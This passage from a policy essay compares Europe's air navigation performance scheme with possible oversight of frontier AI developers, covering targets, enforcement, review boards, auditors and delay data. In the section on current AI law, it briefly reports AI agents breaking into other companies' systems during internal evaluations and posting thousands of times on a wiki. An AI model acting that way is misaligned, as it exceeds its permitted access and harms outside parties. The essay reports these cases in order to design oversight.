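|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Network Manager, from the take-off times it assigns | Airlines, which know how long their flights waited |
| Environment | Eurocontrol, from surveillance data on each aircraft's path | Anyone with flight-track data |
| Cost-efficiency | Provider, from its accounts | Auditors and the supervisory authority |
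| Safety | Provider, from its answers to the questionnaire | Supervisory authority |

A provider would find it hard to hide its delays, because another organisation calculates them. Cost figures and safety grades come from the provider itself, so their accuracy depends more on its honesty and on how closely the authority checks them. Nearly all the evidence about an AI developer's safety also comes from the developer.

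Each authority reports to the Commission by 1 June on the previous year, so the official report on a delay in January 2026 may not arrive until June 2027, 17 months later. According to the Performance Review Board's *Monitoring of performance*, the Board then analyses the results and makes recommendations in an annual report. If an authority finds before its report is due that a provider is missing a target, or is likely to, it must tell the Commission immediately, and the authority or the state must act to correct the problem.

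### An adviser without powers

The European Commission's *New Performance Review Board appointed* (2025) named the Board's seven members in September 2025. The mandate of the old Performance Review Body had ended on 2 June, so the scheme had no review panel for about three months while states were revising their plans.

The European Union's 2024 regulation protects the Board's independence in several ways. Members serve a single five-year term, so they have no reason to seek favour in the hope of reappointment. They may not take instructions, and Commission officials must stay out of the final discussion of each opinion. But the Commission chooses the members, provides the secretariat and sets the priorities for the work programme, and Article 13 gives the Board "a purely advisory role".

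The Performance Review Board's advice still carries weight. Its *PRB Opinion n° 1-2026* (2026) appeared on 3 March. When the Commission opened its examination of the Dutch cost targets 24 days later, it relied on the Board's estimate of how far costs were above the required level (European Commission, *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/865 of 27 March 2026*, 2026).

Few people know this field well, and many of them have worked for the organisations that the Board assesses. According to the Performance Review Board's *PRB Members*, its chair, Koen Milis, ran Belgium's civil aviation authority from 2020 to 2025. The Board now assesses a plan that Belgium writes with its neighbours. His earlier job is not evidence of bias, but a review board for frontier AI would also struggle to find independent experts, because most people who understand the newest models have worked for a developer.

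### When a state supervises its own provider

A state may own the provider, write its performance plan and supervise the results. A transport minister who faces a strike by controllers has a reason to accept higher costs, since airlines will pay them.

The European Court of Auditors visited five countries for its 2017 audit and found that supervision was too close to the provider in three of them:

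- In France, the authority and the provider reported to the same director general and shared a budget. Most of the money came from the charges that the authority was supposed to oversee.
- In Hungary, national law let the provider establish the costs on which charges were based, and the authority lacked the resources to supervise it.
- In Spain, the two were not completely separate in the chain of command.

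None of the five countries regularly inspected whether providers had charged airlines only for permitted costs, and the body that reviewed prices for the Commission did not check this either. Between 2012 and 2015, providers spent about €1 billion less on investment than their plans allowed. Airlines paid for the planned investments, and no rule at the time required a refund if a provider never made them. The 2019 regulation generally requires a refund.

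In 2013 the Commission called for stronger and more independent authorities "as a matter of priority", but the auditors saw no change four years later. Stricter rules have applied only since 2 December 2026. Providers may no longer have any say over their supervisor's budget. A provider and its supervisor may still belong to the same ministry, but if they are not legally separate, the state must document how it keeps the supervisor independent.

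France's supreme audit body, the Cour des comptes, has since found the 2024 reforms to be failing and urged a more drastic move towards a privatised model, according to The Connexion's *France urged to overhaul air traffic control after delays*. That could separate the provider from its supervisor, but the provider would still be a monopoly.

### The enforcement ladder

If a plan's targets remain too weak after revision and a detailed examination, the European Commission can order corrective measures. It did so in June 2023 for Belgium and Luxembourg, which had submitted their plan with three neighbours in October 2021. Luxembourg sent a corrected version in September, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/343 of 13 December 2023* (2024), and the Commission asked for an update. The Commission ruled on both countries' final plans on 13 December 2023, as the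 Performance Review Board's *PRB report on the assessment of the draft final performance plans* (2024) records, when nearly four of the plans' five years had passed.

A state that still does not comply can face infringement proceedings, the general procedure against governments that break EU law. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and then refers the state to the Court of Justice. If the state ignores the court's judgment, the Commission can ask the court to fine it.

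A Greek case shows how slowly enforcement works. It concerned landing procedures based on modern navigation equipment rather than the performance scheme, but the steps are the same. Greece should have published these procedures for 44 runway ends by December 2020, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers Greece to court for incomplete implementation of regulation*. Proto Thema's *The Commission refers Greece to the EU Court of Justice* (2025) dates the formal notice to April 2024 and the reasoned opinion to December 2024. The Commission referred Greece to the court in December 2025, five years after the deadline.

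Vague duties are harder still to enforce. According to EU Reporter, the Commission sent formal notices to states that had made little progress in joining up their airspace, and said this failure contributed to losses of about €5 billion a year. The law required airspace blocks that enabled "optimum use of airspace", and states argued that their cooperation agreements were enough. By the time of the 2017 audit, the Commission had not taken any of them to court.

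Infringement proceedings put pressure on the state but may put very little on the provider. The 2024 regulation tries to put pressure on providers too. Since 2 December 2026, it has required states to have penalties for providers that break the rules, and providers cannot pass the cost on to airlines. From the fifth period, authorities must also order corrective measures when a provider misses its targets for reasons it could have addressed.

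The most severe sanction is to suspend or revoke the provider's certificate, but a state that did this to its only en-route provider might have to close its airspace. An AI regulator's threat to stop the invented developer from selling a model would be much more believable, because most customers could switch to a rival the same day.

### Changing targets during a period

A state can ask to revise its targets under Article 18 of the 2019 regulation, but it must show that an alert threshold has been reached or that the assumptions behind the targets have become significantly and lastingly wrong for reasons nobody could have foreseen. It must also show that it cannot deal with the effects in another way. The Commission must agree that the new targets are consistent with the EU-wide ones. It has seven months to decide, and the change never applies retroactively.

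The Commission fixes the alert thresholds when it sets the EU-wide targets. The thresholds apply to the gap between actual and forecast traffic, measured in flights and in service units, and to changes in a state's reference value for delay.

Suppose the threshold for service units were 10% and the invented provider had 15% less traffic than forecast. Its state could apply for easier targets, but traffic risk sharing would already have reduced the provider's loss from €15 million to €4.4 million. The authority might struggle to show that the provider needed easier targets as well.

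From 2030, Article 27 of the 2024 regulation will require the Commission to revise EU-wide targets itself if changed circumstances or safety considerations make them inadequate. If a war, an epidemic or a natural disaster makes reliable traffic forecasts impossible, a crisis clause will also let the Commission suspend or adapt the whole scheme until forecasts are possible again. In 2020 it needed a special regulation to do this. The Commission must still seek the opinion of a committee of member states. If the committee gives none, the Commission must amend its proposal or take it to an appeal committee.

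Seven months is far too long for AI, because at the pace METR measured, the length of software tasks that agents can complete would triple while the regulator considered the request. The European procedure also exists mainly to protect providers from targets that have become too hard, whereas the greater danger with AI is that targets become too easy.

A regulator could make targets quicker to tighten than to loosen. It would publish alert thresholds in advance, such as a model gaining a listed dangerous ability, an incident above a certain severity, or a new attack that defeats most developers' safeguards. Once a threshold was crossed, a stricter target would apply within 30 days, and developers could object afterwards. A developer that wanted an easier target would have to make its case before the target changed. A crisis clause could suspend payments based on unreliable figures but should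 not suspend the safeguards.

### What the law already requires of AI developers

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to have a process or to report something, and rarely require a particular result.

| Rules | Have a process | Report | Reach a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Write and follow a safety framework, and usually let outsiders test the model | Safety report when a model is released, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Keep risk within limits that the developer defines |
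| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Report with each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | Incidents within 72 hours | None |
| US government testing agreements | Give officials access to models, voluntarily | Share information, voluntarily | None |

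The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

The safety chapter covers the most capable models. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The rule closest to a safety target is that a developer must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. But the developer defines "unacceptable" itself, much as a European state proposes its own targets, and there is no EU-wide figure to compare the definition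 with.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries matter because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during internal evaluations.

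The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report them in California.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version the legislature first passed banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which gave developers a duty to reach a result. The governor and legislators removed the ban when they brought the law closer to California's.

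Texas has a different type of rule, which since January 2026 has prohibited anyone from developing AI with the intent of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. It would not cover a developer that was merely careless.

The US government reviews some models under agreements with developers, not under a licensing law. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which attackers could have combined with other methods to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These reviews can find real problems, but the agreements gave officials no power to stop a release.

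Some federal proposals would regulate AI developers, while others would stop states from regulating AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

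### What a reviewer needs to see

An air navigation provider's main secrets are commercial, but an AI developer's secrets include the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

Reviewers still need more access than a customer has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers who can only send questions to a model will miss dangers they could find by examining its internal workings or retraining it. They can do this on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights. They should also see the logs of what AI agents did inside the company, because a model that behaves well in a test can behave badly in use.

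The AI Act already lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It also provides for a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Like the Performance Review Board, the panel can warn the Commission, which then decides what to do.

### A government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute and the American centre are the closest existing candidates for the review board's job. They employ technical staff, have tested several developers' models and do not depend on developers for funding. But neither is a regulator, and developers can often win the loyalty of these bodies' staff, or hire them away, with salaries few governments could match.

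Governments can also change what an institute works on. In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The British institute shifted its focus towards security and crime, and the American one towards standards and competitiveness. National security tests became more prominent at both. That may be sensible, but an adviser whose mission changes with the minister cannot easily hold developers to the same standard from year to year.

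Governments are also customers of AI developers. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that relies on a developer's models, or sees the developer as a national asset, has some of the same mixed motives as a European state that owns its air navigation provider.

### The case for private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private companies to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these private regulators. Ball's proposal, by contrast, is optional and rewards certified developers with protection from some lawsuits.

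Private verifiers could pay more than governments and hire faster. They would compete to invent better tests, and one verifier could work in several countries. Officials would need to know whether each verifier was getting results, but not how to test every new model. Hadfield and Clark's approach fits performance targets well, because the public authority still chooses the target.

The obvious objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Verifiers would also have very few clients. If three verifiers shared five developers, each would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one could cost it more than half its income. To detect excessive leniency, officials would need much of the expertise that the arrangement was meant to save. A low accident rate would not help them, because a few years without a catastrophe reveal little about the risk of a rare one.

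Europe has seen this problem with medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, approved its quality system without testing the implants. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and the implant maker's founder admitted that staff had hidden the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants.

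An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

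The same rules would address much of the objection to private verifiers. If five developers, each with annual revenue of €10 billion, paid 0.2% of it (€20 million) into a fund, the regulator would have €100 million a year to pay verifiers. It would assign them, rotate them between developers, and have its own staff repeat perhaps a tenth of the tests. The regulator would need some expertise, but far less than if it ran every test itself.

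Ordinary auditors whom the developer chooses and pays are the weakest option and the easiest to introduce. The voluntary White House Accord relies on outside audits. Such audits can catch careless mistakes, but they are poor protection against a company that wants to hide something, as the factories in Gujarat did, unless the regulator chooses and pays the auditor.

### Developers that can leave

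Unlike an en-route provider, which cannot move its airspace to another country, an AI developer can move its headquarters or train its models elsewhere, although leaving a large market is costly. The AI Act therefore applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Developers can respond by holding products back. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. A government that fears losing access to the best models may enforce its rules less strictly. Rules that depend on sales also do not cover a model that a company uses only internally in another country. The country where the developer works has to regulate that use, which puts the United States and, increasingly, China in a much stronger position than the EU.

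A national review board would need protection from the resulting pressure. It could copy the European Board's single fixed terms and published opinions, but it should also have the power to make binding findings of fact, which the European Board lacks. If it found that a developer had failed a safeguard test, ministers could still allow the release, but they would have to do so publicly, give their reasons, and not claim that the developer had passed.

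## Judge what the scheme has achieved in Europe

Since 2012, European providers have generally kept their costs down and missed their delay targets. Anyone thinking of copying the scheme needs to know whether keeping costs down caused providers to miss those targets. That is hard to establish, because almost every state joined the scheme at the same time, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine later disrupted air traffic across the continent.

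### Three ways to count delay

Published figures for average minutes of delay per flight in EUROCONTROL's network vary by a factor of about eight, depending on what they include.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| En-route delay: waiting on the ground because of limits in the airspace ahead | 2.13 | 1.7 |
| Total flow-management delay: en-route delay plus waiting because of limits at airports | 2.9 | 2.4 |
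| All departure delay, including airlines' own problems and late incoming aircraft | 17.5 | 14.6 |

The EU-wide capacity target applies to average en-route delay per flight, which looks small because it includes flights that left on time. According to the Performance Review Commission, only 12.6% of flights had an en-route delay in 2024, and those flights waited about 17 minutes each.

### Results against the targets

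| Period | En-route delay per flight, year by year | EU-wide target |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 0.62, 0.53, 0.60 | 0.5 by 2014 |
| 2015–2019 | 0.73, 0.86, 0.88, 1.74, 1.57 | 0.5 |
| 2020–2024 | 0.33, 0.29, 1.74, 1.80, 2.13 | 0.5 from 2022 |
| 2025 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The delays in this table cover the whole EUROCONTROL area, which is larger than the EU scheme's, but delays are similar in both. For 2022, the Performance Review Body's *PRB Annual Monitoring Report (AMR)* put en-route delay within the scheme at 1.69 minutes.

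Average en-route delay fell below half a minute per flight only in 2020 and 2021, when few aircraft were flying. It doubled between 2017 and 2018, and in 2024 it was the highest since 2001. That year's 22.4 million minutes of en-route delay cost airspace users about 30% as much as en-route control itself.

Delays have fallen since then. *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen* (Fink, 2026) gives total flow-management delay as 3.3 minutes per flight for June to August 2026, of which 2.6 minutes was en-route. The total was 17% lower than in the previous summer, despite 2.4% more flights. Delays are always worst in summer, so these figures are not comparable with the annual ones.

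Results for cost look much better. In 2024 the average en-route unit cost in the scheme was €46.62 against a target of €49.48, according to CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment in Europe’s air traffic* (2025), which cites the Performance Review Board. Both amounts are in 2017 prices, so they are lower than the €55.07 baseline for the current period. In the wider EUROCONTROL area, the 2023 unit cost was the lowest since the Performance Review Commission began work in the late 1990s.

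Airlines have seen little of this in their bills. The provisional average unit rate for 2025 was €65.28, compared with a planned unit cost of €55.99. Repaying losses from the pandemic added €5.00, inflation added €3.46, and other adjustments made up the rest.

Flights have not become more direct. In the EUROCONTROL area, aircraft flew 2.88% further than the shortest route in 2019 and 3.16% further in 2024. Within the scheme, the figure for 2022 was 2.96% against a target of 2.37%, a difference of about 6 km on a 1,000 km flight. The indicator is a poor measure of what providers do, because pilots also add distance when they fly around storms or closed airspace. The Performance Review Body acknowledged in 2023 that some of the scheme's indicators had shortcomings, but kept using them because nobody had agreed on replacements.

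Safety results are the hardest to interpret. Accidents are too rare to show a trend, occurrence rates have no targets, and safety grades are not comparable from one period to the next. Radio interference with satellite navigation is also a new hazard that has little to do with how well providers perform. Up to 38% of European en-route traffic now passes through regions where it regularly disrupts navigation.

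### Providers blame the cost targets

CANSO, which represents the providers, argues that EU cost targets limited how much its members could invest in capacity to handle more flights. It cites the shorter delays of summer 2025 as proof that investment works.

Some of the evidence supports this. Providers took on far fewer trainee controllers between 2010 and 2016, and the Performance Review Commission thinks the most likely reason was cost-cutting after the 2009 recession and the start of the performance scheme. Controllers take years to train, so a provider that cuts its intake saves money at once and runs short of staff later. En-route delay rose slowly from 2014 and surged in 2018. By 2023, states in the scheme had 5% fewer controllers than they had planned.

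Small shortages matter because delay does not grow in proportion to traffic. An extra flight causes no delay while a sector of airspace has room to spare, but once the sector is full, every extra flight has to wait and holds up those behind it. A provider can therefore save on staff for several years without any visible effect and then see delays rise quickly.

### Airlines say they paid for capacity they did not get

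Airlines blame the providers for delays. *Air traffic control delays in Europe* (2026), by the airlines' global trade association, IATA, reports that flights increased by 11.5% between 2015 and 2025, while total flow-management delay rose by 82.7%, from 14.1 million to 25.8 million minutes. IATA puts the cost at €17.5 billion over the period and links more than 70% of it to shortages of capacity and staff.

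IATA also separately counts the delay it considers within providers' control, which excludes weather but includes controllers' strikes. The French provider caused 33% of those minutes and the German provider 19%. Ten of the 39 providers caused 86%. Large countries handle more flights, so some concentration is to be expected, but the Performance Review Commission found that five of Europe's 65 control centres produced 45.5% of en-route delay in 2024 while handling 10.6% of flight hours.

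The providers' investment record weakens their defence. From 2012 to 2016, states in the scheme invested 20% to 28% less than planned each year. The gap closed in 2018, and in 2019 investment was 18% above plan. The plans had already passed through the Commission's cost tests and airlines were paying for them, so at least for this spending, the cost targets did not stop providers from building what they had promised. In 2017, the European Court of Auditors criticised the shortfall. It also concluded that the Single European Sky had encouraged a culture of efficiency, but that charges had not fallen substantially and delays were increasing again.

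In its report on 2022, the Performance Review Body said that some providers did badly for reasons outside their control and others because they had not invested enough in capacity.

Since 2014, providers have never planned enough capacity to meet the network target, and many have delivered less than they planned. The Performance Review Commission noted that they faced "limited consequences" for either failure. In March 2025, the official forecast based on their plans was 2.54 minutes of en-route delay for that year, falling to 1.03 minutes in 2029, so the plans implied Europe would miss its delay target in every year of the fourth period.

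The target was not very realistic either. That forecast included 0.49 minutes of delay per flight from bad weather alone, while the EU-wide target for most years since 2014 was 0.5 minutes. Providers would have had to avoid almost all other delay to meet the target.

### How both sides can be right

The invented provider shows how the scheme can produce the result that both sides describe. Suppose it is short of 20 controllers, who would cost €3 million a year, and its 160,000 flights each wait 0.60 minutes on average. With the extra controllers, the average would fall to 0.20 minutes, which is its pivot value. The Performance Review Commission estimates the cost of delay at €127 a minute, so:

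saving for airlines and passengers = 160,000 × 0.40 × €127 = €8.1 million a year

The maximum penalty for delay is €1 million. What the provider does depends on whether its plan already includes the €3 million.

| | Hires the controllers | Does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| The plan leaves out the €3 million | Loses €3 million | Loses €1 million |
| The plan includes the €3 million | Breaks even | Gains €2 million |

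In the first row, CANSO is right that the cost target discourages hiring, because the provider has to pay for the controllers itself. In the second row, the airlines are right that they pay for controllers who are never hired. In both cases, the provider is €2 million better off if it doesn't hire anyone. The refund rule now covers investments that providers don't make, but not savings on staff.

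A real provider has other reasons to hire. Its government and the airlines complain about delays, and its managers want to run a good service. It may also be unable to hire at short notice. But a larger penalty would help in both rows, and a refund for unfilled posts would help in the second. The Performance Review Commission suggests judging providers on total economic cost, which is the cost of the service plus the cost of delay. On that measure, hiring the controllers is clearly worthwhile. EUROCONTROL's *Air traffic management cost-effectiveness (ACE) benchmarking report (2025 edition)* (2025) found that several of the 38 providers it covers did worse on such a measure in 2023.

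### Who decides what caused a delay

Providers have a further reason to dispute the causes of delay. The Network Manager calculates how long each flight waited, but the provider reports the cause, and only the main one if there are several. Many states ignore weather delays when they calculate rewards and penalties, so a provider with too few controllers on a stormy afternoon benefits if it can attribute the delay to the storm.

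The Performance Review Commission has complained that some of the delay attributed to weather also reflects a shortage of controllers. EUROCONTROL was about to introduce a new code for cases in which more controllers would have provided more capacity, but there had been no similar progress on weather delays. Nobody knows how large the problem is. Weather clearly matters too. According to EUROCONTROL, it caused more than half of en-route delay on 43 days in 2024 and 23 days in 2025, and weather delay fell by 38%.

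### What the record can show without a comparison group

Simply comparing costs before and after 2012 gives the scheme too much credit, because en-route unit costs had been falling since at least 2003, as traffic grew and total costs stayed roughly level. If the invented provider handled 10% more traffic with the same €100 million, its unit cost would drop from €100 to about €91 without any new effort to save money. Between 2008 and 2023, European providers handled 21.8% more flight hours with only 2.6% more controller hours. The scheme may have helped to keep total costs level, but without it unit costs could equally have fallen more slowly or faster.

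The same caution applies to delays. The fall in trainee numbers began in 2010, two years before the scheme started, so the recession must explain part of it. Providers may also have cut recruitment early because they knew the cost targets were coming.

The pandemic and the war explain part of the more recent delays. During the pandemic, experienced controllers left and providers trained fewer new ones. The closure of Ukraine's airspace in February 2022 then pushed traffic into neighbouring countries. Both events made an existing shortage worse, but neither can explain the delay of 1.74 minutes in 2018, which was the same as in 2022.

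Traffic also explains only part of the difference in delay between countries. In 2025 Germany handled 7% fewer flights than in 2019 but caused 14% of en-route delay. Austria handled 23% more, but its control centre was not among the seven with the longest delays. In September 2025, NAV Portugal (2025) reported average en-route delay of 0.26 minutes for the year so far, below its target of 0.30. Marseille's control centre ended the year at 2.6 minutes.

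Delay from capacity and staffing problems fell by 87% in Hungary in 2025 and rose by 67% in France, although providers in both countries operate under the same EU rules. Local management, staffing and traffic are therefore more likely to explain the recent changes than the scheme as a whole.

The improvement in 2026 also has several possible causes. *EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays* (Orban, 2026) reports the fall at a centre whose traffic hardly changed, so fewer flights cannot explain it. Across the network, EUROCONTROL credits new procedures that direct flights around storms and full sectors. By early August these had avoided about 2 million minutes of delay, according to EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026), which is roughly a tenth of all en-route delay in 2025. The procedures result more from coordination by the Network Manager than from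 any provider's reward or penalty.

Forecasts cannot replace a comparison group either. If the official forecast for 2025 had been used to estimate what would happen without further action, the actual result of 1.7 minutes would have counted as a one-third reduction. An overly pessimistic forecast would have produced the same apparent reduction.

### Providers outside the scheme

Testing the scheme's effect would require comparing the providers it covers with similar ones it does not. Europe has some providers outside the scheme, but they are small or unusual. Of the seven control centres with the highest en-route delay per flight in 2025, five were in the scheme and two, Skopje and Sarajevo, were outside it. The scheme covers a similar share of all Europe's centres, so this gives no sign of an effect in either direction. Traffic also grew rapidly at Skopje and Sarajevo, by 8% and 11% in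 a year.

Britain has left the scheme, but its price controls are too similar for a useful comparison.

Canada's system differs more from Europe's. NAV CANADA, a private non-profit company, sets its own charges, which by law may not bring in more than it needs to cover its costs. That is close to the full cost recovery that Europe abandoned. Canada still has staffing problems. In the summers of 2025 and 2026, NAV CANADA restricted flights at the country's four main airports because of staff shortages or faulty equipment, although less often in 2026. The United States pays for air traffic control mostly through taxes on tickets and fuel, and its government has struggled for years to hire enough controllers.

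A provider can therefore run short of controllers without a European cost target. This weakens the claim that cost targets alone explain Europe's shortage, though they could still have made it worse. Canada reports the share of flights affected rather than the minutes lost, so its results are hard to compare with Europe's.

Economists have studied what makes European providers efficient, but they have mostly not focused on the performance scheme. Nicole Adler and colleagues, in *Motivating air navigation service provider performance* (2020), found that providers with a mix of public and private owners, including users of the service, were more efficient than state agencies and state-owned companies. That result concerns ownership and does not isolate the scheme's effect.

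A more direct study would compare providers that the scheme put under different amounts of pressure. CANSO's argument would be much stronger if the providers with the strictest cost targets in 2012 cut their trainee numbers most and had the largest increases in delay from 2018. Researchers would also have to account for why some targets were stricter, since the Commission usually sets stricter targets for expensive providers, which may have had other problems.

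### What AI regulators can learn from the missing trainees

On balance, the European record fits, but does not prove, the view that the scheme rewarded savings more strongly than it punished delay, and that some providers responded by putting off recruitment and investment. The risk is still serious enough to plan for because the damage took so long to appear. Providers cut their intake of trainees from 2010, and the worst delays came eight or more years later.

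The European scheme counted every minute of delay, but it did not reward preparation for future capacity, such as the number of trainees. Safety work at an AI developer has the same problem. Suppose the invented developer cuts the team that looks for unknown dangers from forty researchers to twenty, saving €1 million on each. It saves €20 million that year, while its safeguard scores, reporting times and number of known incidents may not change. The loss would show only when a later model did something that the missing researchers might have foreseen.

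Such a regulator should therefore monitor preparation as well as results. It could ask each developer to commit a set amount of staff and computing power to this research, publish how much the developer actually provided, and charge it for any shortfall, as Europe now does with investments. A developer could meet that commitment by reclassifying its product engineers as researchers, so outside reviewers would also need to see what the research had found.
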